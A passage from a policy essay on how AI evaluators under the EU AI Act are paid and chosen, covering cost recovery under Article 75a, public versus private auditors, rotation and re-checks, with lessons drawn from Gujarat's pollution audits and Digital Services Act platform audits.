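FTI went further, for example by running readability tests on X's terms of service. Holznagel allows that X may also have complied less than the others. The Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly found that the first round of risk assessments and audits, as a whole, gave too little detail about data, metrics and methods.

Payment by the client only partly explains these weaknesses. The obligations were also new, and the Commission had not said what a good risk assessment looks like. An auditor paid from public funds would have faced the same uncertainty, but would have had less reason to resolve it in the platform's favour.

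### Who pays under the AI Act

An expert whom the AI Office appoints does not depend on the company for her fee, but under Article 75a(1) the company may end up paying for the work. The AI Office may reclaim "the totality of the costs" of its supervision and enforcement "with respect to instances of non-compliance", including human and technical resources. The rule draws on Article 15 of the EU's general law on product checks, which mentions the cost of testing. The AI Office could almost certainly reclaim an outside expert's fee.

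If the AI Office finds no breach, it cannot charge the company under this rule, so the EU budget covers the cost. The company still pays its own costs, such as staff time and the computing power for the tests. In Britain's skilled person reviews, by contrast, the company normally pays for the reviewer whatever the result.

Suppose the AI Office spends €600,000 testing a chatbot. It can recover the money only if it proves a breach. That could tempt a small office to call a doubtful result a breach, or to investigate only when it expects to prove one. The second temptation may be more damaging, because a regulator also needs to examine products that seem safe.

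Several things weaken this bias. Officials' salaries do not depend on the result, and the company can challenge the decision in court. Fines go to the general EU budget under Article 75c(7), so the AI Office gains nothing directly by imposing them. Article 75a does not specify where reclaimed costs go, but EU revenue ordinarily goes into the general budget. If reclaimed costs do too, the AI Office would not gain financially from a finding of non-compliance.

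The expert's contract matters more. If the AI Office paid her only after recovering the money from the company, she would have a direct interest in finding a breach. It should pay her the same fee on the same date whatever she finds. She might still want to please officials to win the next contract, and re-checks would help against that too.

The wording also leaves unclear what a company owes in some cases. If an expert examines five possible breaches and confirms one, the company could argue that it owes only the share of the cost connected with that one. The AI Office could answer that it had to examine the whole product to find the breach. Under Article 75b, a company can also offer commitments, such as a better filter, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. The AI Office would then not have formally established non-compliance, so it might be unable to recover its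 costs unless the company agreed to pay them in the settlement. This could lead an office short of money to prefer a long dispute, even when a settlement would fix the problem sooner.

Article 75a(1) covers only AI systems. Article 92, on general-purpose models, has no matching rule, so the Commission probably has to pay for those evaluations even when they reveal a serious breach. Article 75a(1) also doesn't cover notified bodies, because the provider pays them directly.

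A levy would avoid most of these problems. The Digital Services Act already makes very large platforms pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee, whether or not they have broken the law. A similar fee from the largest AI providers could fund evaluations the way the central fund paid Gujarat's auditors. No provider's bill would depend on what an evaluator found, though providers would object to paying for inspections of their competitors.

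### Public or private evaluators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine regulated areas and made an early case for public evaluators. It recommended that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that need access to a model's internals, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public oversight could examine governance and security, and test models from the outside. The paper suggested that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this work, far more than the AI Office's safety unit has.

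Brundage and colleagues put more weight on private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, so that society does not depend entirely on governments having enough expertise, capacity and speed. To protect auditors' independence, they would standardise contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent analysis of audit quality. This would resemble Gujarat's re-checks, though companies should pay into a common fund, because a developer that paid for a review of its own auditor would recreate the original conflict of interest.

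Both sides want private auditors overseen by a public body, and they differ mainly on who should run the most sensitive tests. A public authority running those tests could hire private specialists at commercial rates, which would answer the obvious objection that government salaries cannot match the industry's. Gujarat's central fund, for example, paid auditors nearly twice the market price and had more volunteers than places.

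Public employees are not necessarily stricter than private auditors. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because state inspections did not seem to be enforcing the pollution limits. A company does not control a public evaluator's pay, but officials may still be overworked, poorly trained or under political pressure, so someone should re-check their work too.

Rotation also means that new auditors start out knowing less about the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where they need time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new auditors there worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year. The evidence also suggested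 that audits were of lower quality in the first three years than later. An evaluator new to an AI laboratory would have to learn its internal tools, and might miss a problem that her predecessor would have recognised.

Long relationships, on the other hand, may make auditors more lenient. In the supply-chain study, auditors who had visited a factory before reported fewer violations when they returned. A single fixed term of perhaps three years, which the company can neither shorten nor renew, would be a reasonable compromise. The evaluator would have time to learn, and the company could not drop her after a bad report in the first year.

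The random draw would be harder to copy. The Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, far more than there are qualified AI evaluators. If five evaluators were qualified and two of them had conflicts of interest, the authority would be drawing from three. That would still be better than letting the developer choose, but the developer could guess the likely evaluators in advance and try to cultivate all of them.

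A re-check can also reveal less in AI testing than in pollution measurement. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods, so a large gap between their figure and the auditor's usually meant that the auditor's was false. Suppose an AI auditor gives a model ten attempts at each hacking task and correctly reports that it completed none. A second team that repeats the test will probably get the same result. Neither will discover that the model succeeds once in every 200 attempts, which would be enough for a patient attacker.

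An auditor can therefore please a developer without falsifying results, by choosing an easy test, much as the platform auditors accepted the platforms' own definitions. If a central fund paid her, she would no longer have a reason to please the developer, but she might still choose an easy test to save time. To prevent this, the authority would have to prescribe the test procedure, or ask the second team to design a harder test instead of repeating the first one.
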